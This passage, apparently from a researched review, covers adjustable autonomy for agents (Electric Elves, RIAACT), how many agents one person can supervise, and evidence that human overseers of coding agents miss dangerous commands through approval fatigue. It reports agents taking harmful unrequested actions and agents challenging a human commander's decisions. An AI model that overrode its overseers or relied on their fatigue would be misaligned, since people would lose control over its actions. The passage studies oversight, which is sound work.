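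Each problem had an easier version that agents could solve by looking only at their neighbours, and a harder one that required coordination across the network. The easier version of colouring had one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so every agent could find a free colour. The harder version had only three colours, and a choice that didn't conflict with an agent's neighbours could still leave a distant agent with no free colour.

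The agents received one of five levels of guidance, from none to complete pseudocode, an outline of a program written for human readers. At the levels in between, they received either the helper functions, which carry out single steps, or the main procedure, which puts the steps in order. For the easier problems, the guidance came from a simple algorithm that settles clashes between neighbours by priority. The table shows the errors made by agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over 15 networks.

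| Guidance | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper functions, described in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper functions, in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure, in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Complete pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

The measure is ln(1 + e²), where e is the number of mistakes. In colouring, the average was equivalent to about 2.5 clashing pairs of neighbours without guidance, and to less than one with helper functions in pseudocode. In matching, complete pseudocode gave considerably worse results than no guidance.

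The researchers also tested the harder problems with guidance from the same simple algorithm and from a search that goes through the agents in order and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a dead end. Across the easier and harder problems, guidance on helper functions gave Gemini the lowest error in eight of nine comparisons. Rachmut and colleagues conclude that partial guidance works best, particularly when it comes from a simple algorithm.

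With only 15 networks, most of these gains are too small to be reliable. The best guidance beat no guidance by more than twice the combined standard error in only two of the nine comparisons, those on the easier colouring problem and the harder version of vertex cover. For vertex cover, the best guidance was the complete pseudocode for the search, contrary to the general pattern.

The effect of guidance also depended on the model. Agents using Llama-3.1-8B generally improved with any form of guidance, while those using Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed. Both are small models, and neither produced a completely correct solution to any of the easier problems. More capable models might follow a complete algorithm better, or might need less guidance.

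The researchers also ran the same algorithms as ordinary code, without a language model. The code made no mistakes on the easier problems, so a developer who already has a complete algorithm for a problem can run it directly instead of having language models imitate it. On the harder problems, the code was limited to the same number of message rounds as the agents, so its search could not finish, and some of the Gemini agents found better solutions than the code did.

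## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

The teams in the LATTE trials settled every control decision among themselves, but the engineer's coding agents can't always do that. If the format's specification allows two readings of a date field, for example, the writer agent must either guess or ask her. Researchers began developing rules for this choice in the 1990s. The early rules suited one person working with one program but failed when other people or agents had to wait for the answer.

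### Asking once

The simplest rule is to ask if the expected gain from the person's answer exceeds the cost of interrupting them. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied a rule of this kind to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or enter an appointment. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. It could then act, ask or do nothing, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For acting, this is

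EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

where u is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the values are as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

| | The user wants help | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Acting then has an expected utility of p, asking has 0.8, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, the program needs more confidence to act when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then.

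If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It could give up because nobody else was waiting, and at worst the user had to enter the appointment by hand.

If the writer agent asks about the date field while the engineer is in a meeting, withdrawing the question doesn't help, because the decision still has to be made and the tests can't start until the writer is finished. Other early rules required an agent to hand over a decision when it was uncertain, when a mistake could cause serious harm, or when it lacked the ability to decide. None of these rules covers what the agent should do if ten minutes pass without a reply.

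### The Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how this problem affected their own meetings. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each person a software agent named Friday. The Fridays worked as a team, using Tambe's STEAM rules, to reschedule meetings, find speakers for research talks and order lunch.

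The most common and hardest decision was whether a user would arrive at a meeting on time. Friday had some evidence, such as the position of the user's handheld computer, but the user usually knew more. If Friday stayed silent, colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room, but if it wrongly announced that the user wasn't coming, they might start without someone they needed.

The first version of Friday learned from its user. Whenever it had to make a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should ask first.

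Early tests were promising, but when the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, even while other people were waiting too. The researchers then added a time-out. If the user hadn't replied after five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
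- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time-out treated all decisions alike, although a wrong cancellation does far more harm than a short delay. The repeated postponements happened because Friday applied a learned rule correctly each time but didn't evaluate the sequence as a whole. The delays added up to about four hours, and a single long postponement would have been much less of a nuisance. Scerri and colleagues thought Friday might have learned better rules, but only from a very large amount of training data.

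### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single request with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until someone makes the decision. The steps can include coordination changes, such as postponing a meeting, as well as transfers of control. In their notation, A is the agent, H is the human and D is a coordination change:

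| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once |
| H | The agent asks the person and waits as long as necessary |
| H(5)A | The agent asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDA | The agent asks, postpones the deadline if no answer comes, and decides if the person still hasn't answered |
| ADH | The agent tries to decide, buys time if it can't, then asks the person |

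Friday's time-out amounted to using H(5)A every time its rules told it to ask. To find out when another strategy would be better, Scerri and colleagues built a mathematical model with four elements:

- Decision quality, Q, is the expected value of a decision by a particular person or agent, including the chance and cost of a mistake.
- Response probability, P(t), describes how likely the person is to answer at each time t.
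- Wait cost, W(t), is the loss to the team if nobody has decided by time t.
- A coordination change buys a certain amount of time at a certain cost.

The expected utility of a strategy without coordination changes is

EU = ∫ P(t) · (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

taken over all times from zero onwards. For each time at which a decision might arrive, the formula subtracts the wait cost from the decision's quality and weights the result by the probability of a decision at that time. P and Q refer to whoever has control at the time. For a strategy in which the agent takes control back after T minutes, the formula has two parts:

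EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T) · (Q_A − W(T))

Here S(T) is the probability that the person hasn't answered by time T. The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's own decision.

Now suppose the agent makes a coordination change at time Δ that buys b minutes and costs c. If someone decides at a later time t, the total cost of waiting and rearranging is

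W(Δ) + W(t − b) − W(Δ − b) + c

The team can't recover the wait cost it has already incurred, W(Δ). From then on, the wait cost grows at the rate it would have had b minutes earlier.

### A question about a date field

As an invented example, suppose the engineer's answer to the writer agent's question is worth 10 and the agent's own decision is worth 4. Her response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so her chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has waited. Waiting t minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.02t², which is 0.5 after 5 minutes, 2 after 10 and 8 after 20. This accelerating loss is plausible for the coding team because the other agents have tasks to do at first but gradually run out of them.

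| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: the agent decides at once | 4.00 |
| H: the agent waits for the engineer | 6.00 |
| H(15)A: the agent takes control back after 15 minutes | 6.89 |
| H(15)DH(15)A: at 15 minutes, the agent postpones the deadline and asks once more | 7.43 |

If the agent waits indefinitely, the average of t² is 2 × 10² = 200, so the expected utility is 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6.

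With a limit of 15 minutes, the engineer has a 77.7% chance of answering in time, and those answers contribute 7.00 after subtracting the penalty for waiting. In the remaining 22.3% of cases, the agent's decision is worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which contributes −0.11 and brings the total to 6.89.

In the last strategy, the agent responds to 15 minutes of silence by rearranging the work so that the team needs the answer 15 minutes later. This lowers utility by 0.5. The agent then faces the original problem again, which has an expected utility of 6.89, but the wait has already lowered utility by 4.5. The total is 6.89 − 4.5 − 0.5 = 1.89, compared with −0.5 if the agent had decided by itself. Because the agent reaches this point only 22.3% of the time, the postponement raises overall expected utility by 0.53.

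With these numbers, the best time for the agent to take control back is after 15 minutes. In any minute, the engineer has about a one in ten chance of answering, and her answer is worth 6 more than the agent's, so waiting has an expected gain of 0.6 per minute. After t minutes, the loss from waiting grows by 0.04t per minute, which reaches 0.6 at 15 minutes and exceeds the expected gain after that.

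The best limit depends heavily on how much harm the agent could do. Suppose its decision is worth −10 on average, because a wrong guess would break other people's programs. The gain from waiting is then 2 per minute, and the best limit is 50 minutes, with an expected utility of 6.03. A five-minute limit gives an expected utility of −2.49. For the original question, the same five-minute limit gives 6.00, so a developer who tested it only on harmless questions would not notice the problem.

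If the wait cost rises steadily, it never makes sense to take control back. With a constant cost of k per minute, the expected utility of H(T)A is

4 + (1 − e^(−T/10)) · (6 − 10k)

If k is below 0.6, this rises with T, so the agent should wait for the engineer however long she takes. If k is above 0.6, it falls with T, so the agent should decide at once. Taking control back after a wait always gives a result between those of waiting as long as needed and deciding at once. With k = 0.3, for instance, waiting as long as needed is worth 7.00, taking control back after 15 minutes is worth 6.33, and deciding at once is worth 4.00.

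Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in more general terms. An agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person if the harm from waiting doesn't grow faster over time and the chance of an answer stays constant. Either condition can fail in practice. Deadlines make the harm grow faster, and the chance of an answer often falls over time because someone who hasn't replied for half an hour may have gone home.

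Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone who hardly ever answers is unlikely to reply even with it. In the example, postponing after 15 minutes is worthwhile as long as it reduces utility by less than 2.89. If a second postponement had the same 0.5 reduction as the first, it would still raise expected utility overall, from 7.43 to 7.55, but further postponements could never raise it above 7.58. In practice, each delay annoys people more than the one before. Scerri and colleagues show that any number of coordination changes is optimal in some situation, so no fixed number is always best.

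They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and calculated the best strategy for each group. In 70% of cases, that strategy transferred control more than once. If waiting did very little harm, the agent mostly handed the decision to the best decision-maker. If waiting did a lot of harm, the agent usually gave that decision-maker a brief chance and then took control back. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes.

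### A plan for every situation

For the Electric Elves, the chance of a quick reply depended on where the user was. People at their workstations answered in five minutes on average, while those who received the question on a handheld computer took an hour. Scerri and colleagues used estimates like these to calculate the expected utility of several strategies:

| Meeting | User's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
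|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, active participant | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| | Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| | Meeting room | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, passive participant | Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| | Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| | Meeting room | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Nobody measured such losses, so the table is more useful for ranking strategies than for judging how much they differ. Most of the benefit comes from asking a person and then taking control back. Postponing after asking helps in only one of the six cases, and only by 0.15.

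Because users moved around, Friday needed a plan that could change with the situation. Scerri and colleagues calculated one using a Markov decision process, which is a standard model for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. For a meeting, it works like this:

1. The developers list the possible states. A state records facts such as who has control of the decision, where the user is, how long remains before the meeting, and how often Friday has postponed it.
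2. For each state, they list the available actions, such as asking, waiting, postponing, or announcing that the user will or won't attend.
3. They estimate the probability that each action will lead to each other state, and assign rewards and costs.
4. A program repeatedly updates the value of every state, using the values of the states that might follow it, until it finds the best action for each.

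The process for one meeting had about 2,800 states, and its result was a policy that listed the best action in each state. Under one policy, Friday first asked the user, then waited, and finally postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. The policy also accounted for later steps, so Friday could choose one long delay over many short ones, which carried a higher total penalty. The developers set an infinite penalty for postponing the same meeting a fourth time.

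When users stayed in one place, the policy chose the highest-scoring strategy in the table, or one tied for highest, in all six cases. However, this comparison ignores any postponements Friday made before asking, and in four of the cases Friday began by postponing twice.

A fixed rule was good enough for the auctions the agents held to choose speakers for research talks, because response times and costs hardly varied. Each Friday could bid on its user's behalf, and an agent or the group's leader then picked the winner. The researchers tried replacing the Markov decision process with three lines of code that always used one strategy, and tested both on records of three auctions. The Markov decision process closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining, and the three-line version with 26%, 20% and 23%.

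Some evidence suggests that the model also applies outside the office. Another group had tested four ways of controlling robots, from direct steering by a person to full autonomy, and found that more autonomous robots coped better when the person neglected them. When Scerri and colleagues represented the four designs as strategies, their model produced curves of a similar shape. The results were already known, so this is a weaker test than a prediction would have been.

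### Limits that users set themselves

A calculated policy depends on accurate estimates, and users sometimes knew things that the developers didn't. Few users could have expressed this knowledge as probabilities and rewards, so Scerri and colleagues let them impose safety constraints, which forbid or require particular actions or states. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answered questions at her desk could forbid her agent to decide without her when she was there.

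The agent has to plan ahead to obey these limits. If a user forbids meetings at noon, Friday can't postpone an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes, but it can postpone the meeting by two hours. If every action in some state would break a constraint, the program forbids that state and any earlier action that might lead to it. If an action or state is required, the agent must choose a course that is certain to lead to it.

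When Friday compares actions, it first avoids forbidden ones, then satisfies as many requirements as possible, and only then maximises expected utility. This is more secure than an ordinary penalty for breaking a rule, because a large enough benefit could outweigh a penalty but can't justify breaking a prohibition. If a requirement conflicts with a prohibition, the agent follows the prohibition and can tell the user about the conflict.

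Scerri and colleagues proved that if their algorithm marks a starting state as safe, an agent following the policy has no chance of breaking a prohibition. The proof covers only the outcomes that the model includes for each action, so it doesn't apply if the developers left out a real possibility, such as another program moving the meeting to noon.

Constraints also reduced computation. Combining all ten constraints from the users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time to produce a policy by 28%. The agent still had many decisions to make, and no single user was able or willing to supply as many as ten constraints.

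### Months of daily use

Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes themselves. They also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions. The group leader stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

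Group members sent very few emails about delays during this period because the agents reported the delays for them. After the Markov decision process replaced the learned rules, Friday didn't repeat any of the serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers who built the system were among its users. The study also covered too few meetings to rule out rare serious mistakes. Even if the new method had handled 700 independent meetings without one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 230. That might be acceptable for rescheduling meetings but not for publishing software that thousands of programs depend on.

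The system also had drawbacks that the expected-utility calculation did not include. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page.

### Why the agents asked most at middling costs

Scerri and colleagues tested how the cost of a coordination change affects how often an agent asks for help. They varied the cost of rescheduling and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask for help. As the cost increased, the number of these states rose and then fell, so Friday was least autonomous when the cost was moderate, not when it was highest, as one might expect.

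When rescheduling caused little disruption, Friday could postpone a meeting without asking, because a mistake did little harm. When rescheduling was very disruptive, Friday could safely rule out postponing, and it more often just announced that the user wasn't attending. When the disruption was moderate, the right choice was less clear, and the user's knowledge was more useful.

The same thing happened when the researchers varied how harmful it was to keep colleagues waiting. When the harm was high, Friday acted alone because a reply might be slow. When it was low, Friday also acted alone, because the main harm from a wrong decision was that people had to wait. The date field example is different, since misreading the specification does harm even if nobody has to wait. There, reducing the harm from waiting always makes asking more attractive.

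These results count states in a policy, so they don't show how often Friday interrupted people. Users might rarely have been in some of the states where it would ask. Still, the results mean that a rule such as "ask whenever a change is expensive" can send a person many questions with obvious answers. Asking is worthwhile only when the answer could plausibly change what the agent does.

### When the person may be wrong

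Friday treated a user's answer as correct. That is reasonable for a question about the user's own plans, but a person directing a team in an emergency may not know what each agent can see. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, cite earlier disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team perform worse. The coding team could have the same problem if the engineer answered from memory while the writer agent had the current specification open.

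RIAACT adds a step between making a decision and carrying it out. The agents can mark a human decision as inconsistent if they believe it will substantially reduce the team's reward. The person can also disagree with a decision by the agents. The team then either carries out the decision anyway or tries to resolve the disagreement. Resolving it may lead to a better decision, but it takes an uncertain amount of time.

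Schurr and colleagues also criticised earlier methods for dividing time into steps. If the steps are long, an agent may miss the best moment to transfer control, but short steps make the number of states very large. Short steps were the main reason a single meeting in the Electric Elves had about 2,800 states. A longer account, *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009), says that dividing time into steps slows the calculation and makes the resulting policies less accurate. RIAACT instead calculates the value of each action as a continuous function of the time remaining.

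In one example, the best policy leaves a decision with the person if more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline. With less time, it transfers the decision to the agents, which are faster but make worse decisions on average. If the person disagrees with the agents' decision, the team tries to resolve the disagreement only when at least 14.8 seconds remain.

Schurr and colleagues then tested RIAACT in a simulated city with several fires, six fire engines and a simulated human commander. The agents disagreed with a decision the commander had made, and their objection had a 50% chance of being useful. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds. Over 50 runs, teams using RIAACT saved more buildings on average than teams that always accepted or always rejected the commander's decision.

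The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. If resolving one takes 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the team almost always finishes before the deadline. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, it has only about a 5% chance of finishing in time. Schurr and colleagues still report a small, statistically significant advantage with the 12-second mean (p = 0.016). This is surprising, because the team would nearly always do best to carry out the commander's decision immediately, as the teams that always accepted it did.

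The published values also seem to contain an error. A human decision is worth 7.5 buildings if the agents disagree with it but only 6 if they agree, so resolving a disagreement with the commander would make the result worse.

The experiment used a simulated commander, so it shows that the calculation can work when its assumptions are correct, but not how real people respond to objections. RIAACT also doesn't specify how to resolve a disagreement. In the coding team, the writer agent might quote the relevant passage of the specification and ask the engineer to confirm her answer. This helps only if the agent can recognise when its own reading is likely to be better than hers, which is difficult.

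RIAACT can keep several agents from raising the same objection. The agents treat the policy as a team plan. When one detects an inconsistency, the whole team commits to resolving it, and the others don't start attempts of their own. The engineer would therefore receive one message about the date field, even if all five agents noticed the problem.

### Estimates for the coding team

To use a transfer-of-control strategy, the coding team would need to estimate all four elements of the model. Response times are the easiest to estimate, because software can record how long the engineer takes to answer at different times of day. The team can roughly estimate the wait cost from a task graph. This cost is low if an unanswered question affects only the writer and the other agents still have ready tasks, but it rises quickly once they run out. The team can also use the graph to find easy coordination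 changes, such as starting the documentation while the writer waits.

Decision quality is much harder to estimate. Friday's developers could compare its predictions with the times people arrived at hundreds of meetings. But a coding agent may face a question that has never come up before, and the team might not discover a wrong answer until after the release. Until there is better evidence, it probably makes sense for the engineer to forbid the agents to decide alone where a mistake could do the most harm, and to use calculated time limits for the other decisions.

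Scerri and colleagues also treated each decision separately. They acknowledged that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, and that agents should take one another's plans into account. For example, if another agent is about to postpone a meeting anyway, Friday doesn't need to ask its own user about it. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended transfer-of-control strategies to many unmanned aircraft and a few people. In this design, a mobile software agent takes responsibility for a decision and moves around the group until it gets human input or decides by itself.

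In the date field example, the best time limit for the writer agent's question depends on how many other questions the engineer receives. Suppose all five coding agents ask her something at once, and her average response time rises from 10 minutes to 30. The best limit then falls from 15 minutes to 5, and the expected utility of H(5)A is 4.47. If the writer agent still waits for 15 minutes, the expected utility is 3.11, which is less than the 4.00 from deciding at once.

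## How many agents one person can supervise

A team of agents can be too large for one person to supervise, because an operator responds more slowly when more agents need attention. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers estimated the limit from how long each machine could work without attention and how much attention it then needed.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot's performance stays above an acceptable minimum after a person last paid attention to it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts a compass direction and a distance, then travels until it has gone far enough or meets an obstacle. Its user can do something else until it stops. Its neglect time is shorter where the rocks and trees are closer together. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot working properly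 again, including the time to understand the problem.

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the estimate is

N = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each coding agent works acceptably for 24 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the engineer's attention. The fan-out is 24/4 + 1 = 7. After she helps the first agent, she has 24 minutes to help six others before it needs her again, so seven agents take up all her time.

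Researchers can measure fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. They can also give one person too many robots and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. Interaction time is harder to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then used their equation to calculate interaction effort.

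The attention an operator has to spare also indicates how much a robot demands. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot by remote control. People did far more arithmetic when using the more autonomous of two control schemes. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) discusses how a person can use such free time to manage more robots.

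A long neglect time is not always an advantage. A robot that travels at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles although it gets less done. More autonomy can also require more attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Similarly, a coding agent that works for 48 minutes instead of 24 may leave twice as much code to read. If the engineer then needs 8 minutes instead of 4, the fan-out is still 7.

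The formula also assumes that the agents are alike and work independently, but in the coding team, a delay to the shared data structure holds up both the reader and the writer. It assumes that the engineer loses no time remembering what each agent was doing when she switches between them, and that no two agents need her at once. Most importantly, it assumes that she notices immediately when an agent needs her. A stopped robot is easy to notice, but a coding agent that has misread the specification can keep producing code that looks fine.

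### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft and added waiting time, WT, to the estimate:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An aircraft that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed. If each coding agent waits 4 minutes, the fan-out falls from 7 to 24/(4 + 4) + 1 = 4.

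This formula treats waiting time as part of each interaction. That is reasonable when the engineer has failed to notice a problem. But while an agent waits in a queue, the engineer is helping another agent, so the formula counts some of her time twice. With four agents that each work for 24 minutes, wait for 4 minutes and take 4 minutes of attention, she is busy only half the time. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

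The table below is based on a queueing model in which working and interaction times follow exponential distributions with averages of 24 and 4 minutes. In the model, the engineer notices every stopped agent at once and helps them in the order they stopped.

| Agents | Time the engineer is busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 2.2 minutes | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 3.3 minutes | 3.8 |
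| 6 | 74% | 4.6 minutes | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 6.4 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 13.8 minutes | 5.7 |

With seven agents, only about five are working at any moment. Adding more agents cannot raise that average above six, because the engineer can restart at most one agent every 4 minutes and each then works for 24 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the engineer should supervise five agents.

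### Twelve operators with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulated attack on ground targets. Each operator supervised four self-flying aircraft and changed their routes or schedules when something unexpected happened. Nine of the twelve participants had piloting experience, but none had operated unmanned aircraft. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13.

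Three people used each of four displays. The first showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods to the timeline, with suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth had the timeline without the suggestions, but the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Problems that operators hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even when the total included the time operators spent dealing with an aircraft. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their estimate of how many aircraft one person could control, the estimate for the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell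 by 36% even when the computer did the arming and firing.

The suggestions on the third display seem to have made things worse. Operators kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the aircraft, and had long queues late in the session. By the corrected estimate, they could not effectively control even the four aircraft they had.

These comparisons are uncertain because there were only three people per display, and the overall difference between displays in unnoticed problems was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The software also classed a problem as unnoticed if the operator was inactive while it lasted, so it may have counted some time that people spent deciding what to do.

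The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on what that person expects of them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how long a robot can work alone and how long its user thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and the paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between belief and ability grows. If the coding agents can work for 24 minutes but the engineer checks each one after 12, she can manage only 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents. If she leaves them for 40 minutes, each may spend 16 minutes on work that she has to throw away.

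### How attention gets worse

These estimates count minutes of attention as if they were all equally good. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use decades of automation research to argue that this is unrealistic. They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

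Attention can fail within a single session. People find it hard to stay vigilant for rare events, and an engineer who has approved two hundred harmless commands will probably read the next one less carefully, an effect called approval fatigue. People also accept automated advice too readily, even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. The engineer might accept a reviewing agent's summary without noticing that the code contradicts it.

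Loss of skill takes longer. If the agents write all the date-handling code for a year, the engineer may no longer recognise a mistake in it. Someone who has only done the work with agents may never learn to recognise one.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

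Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to correct it, while those who approve every action can refuse one. Users also interrupted for reasons other than correction. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

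People also seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

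To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. An automated check judged the same commands. The overlap between the two follows from Anthropic's published totals:

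| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89%. The testers refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, so blocking a command whenever either objected would have stopped only six more than the check did alone. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

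The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than the engineer would. Anthropic, which was justifying a change to its own product, doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the decline could partly reflect differences between tasks, or between quick and careful testers.

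Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users normally choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents, besides tiring people, erodes the abilities that supervision requires, and that present designs contribute to this. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces reasoning, plans and messages faster than they can read them. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

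The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident explanations that are easy to skim. The agents will then produce more of them, and users will examine the next request even less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and the evidence they collect is stronger for approval fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Results from Anthropic's testers support approval fatigue. For loss of skill, the paper relies on research into other uses of AI, self-reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It describes no experiment that followed engineers for months to see whether supervising agents made them worse at finding errors. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

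Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's experience with search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Anthropic's results suggest that if an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, asking people to approve fewer commands could make the system safer even if their skills decline. People may also pay more attention to larger questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This shows that users are engaged, but not that they catch errors, since someone can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

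The reply doesn't remove the problem of skill, because whoever deals with what the automated check misses will have had less practice. But it narrows the disagreement, because Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks and fewer, better-chosen requests for approval. They also recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and having supervisors record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

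Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor finds them. Repeating this test with the same engineers over a year, alongside a group that worked without agents, would provide much of the missing evidence about skill. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

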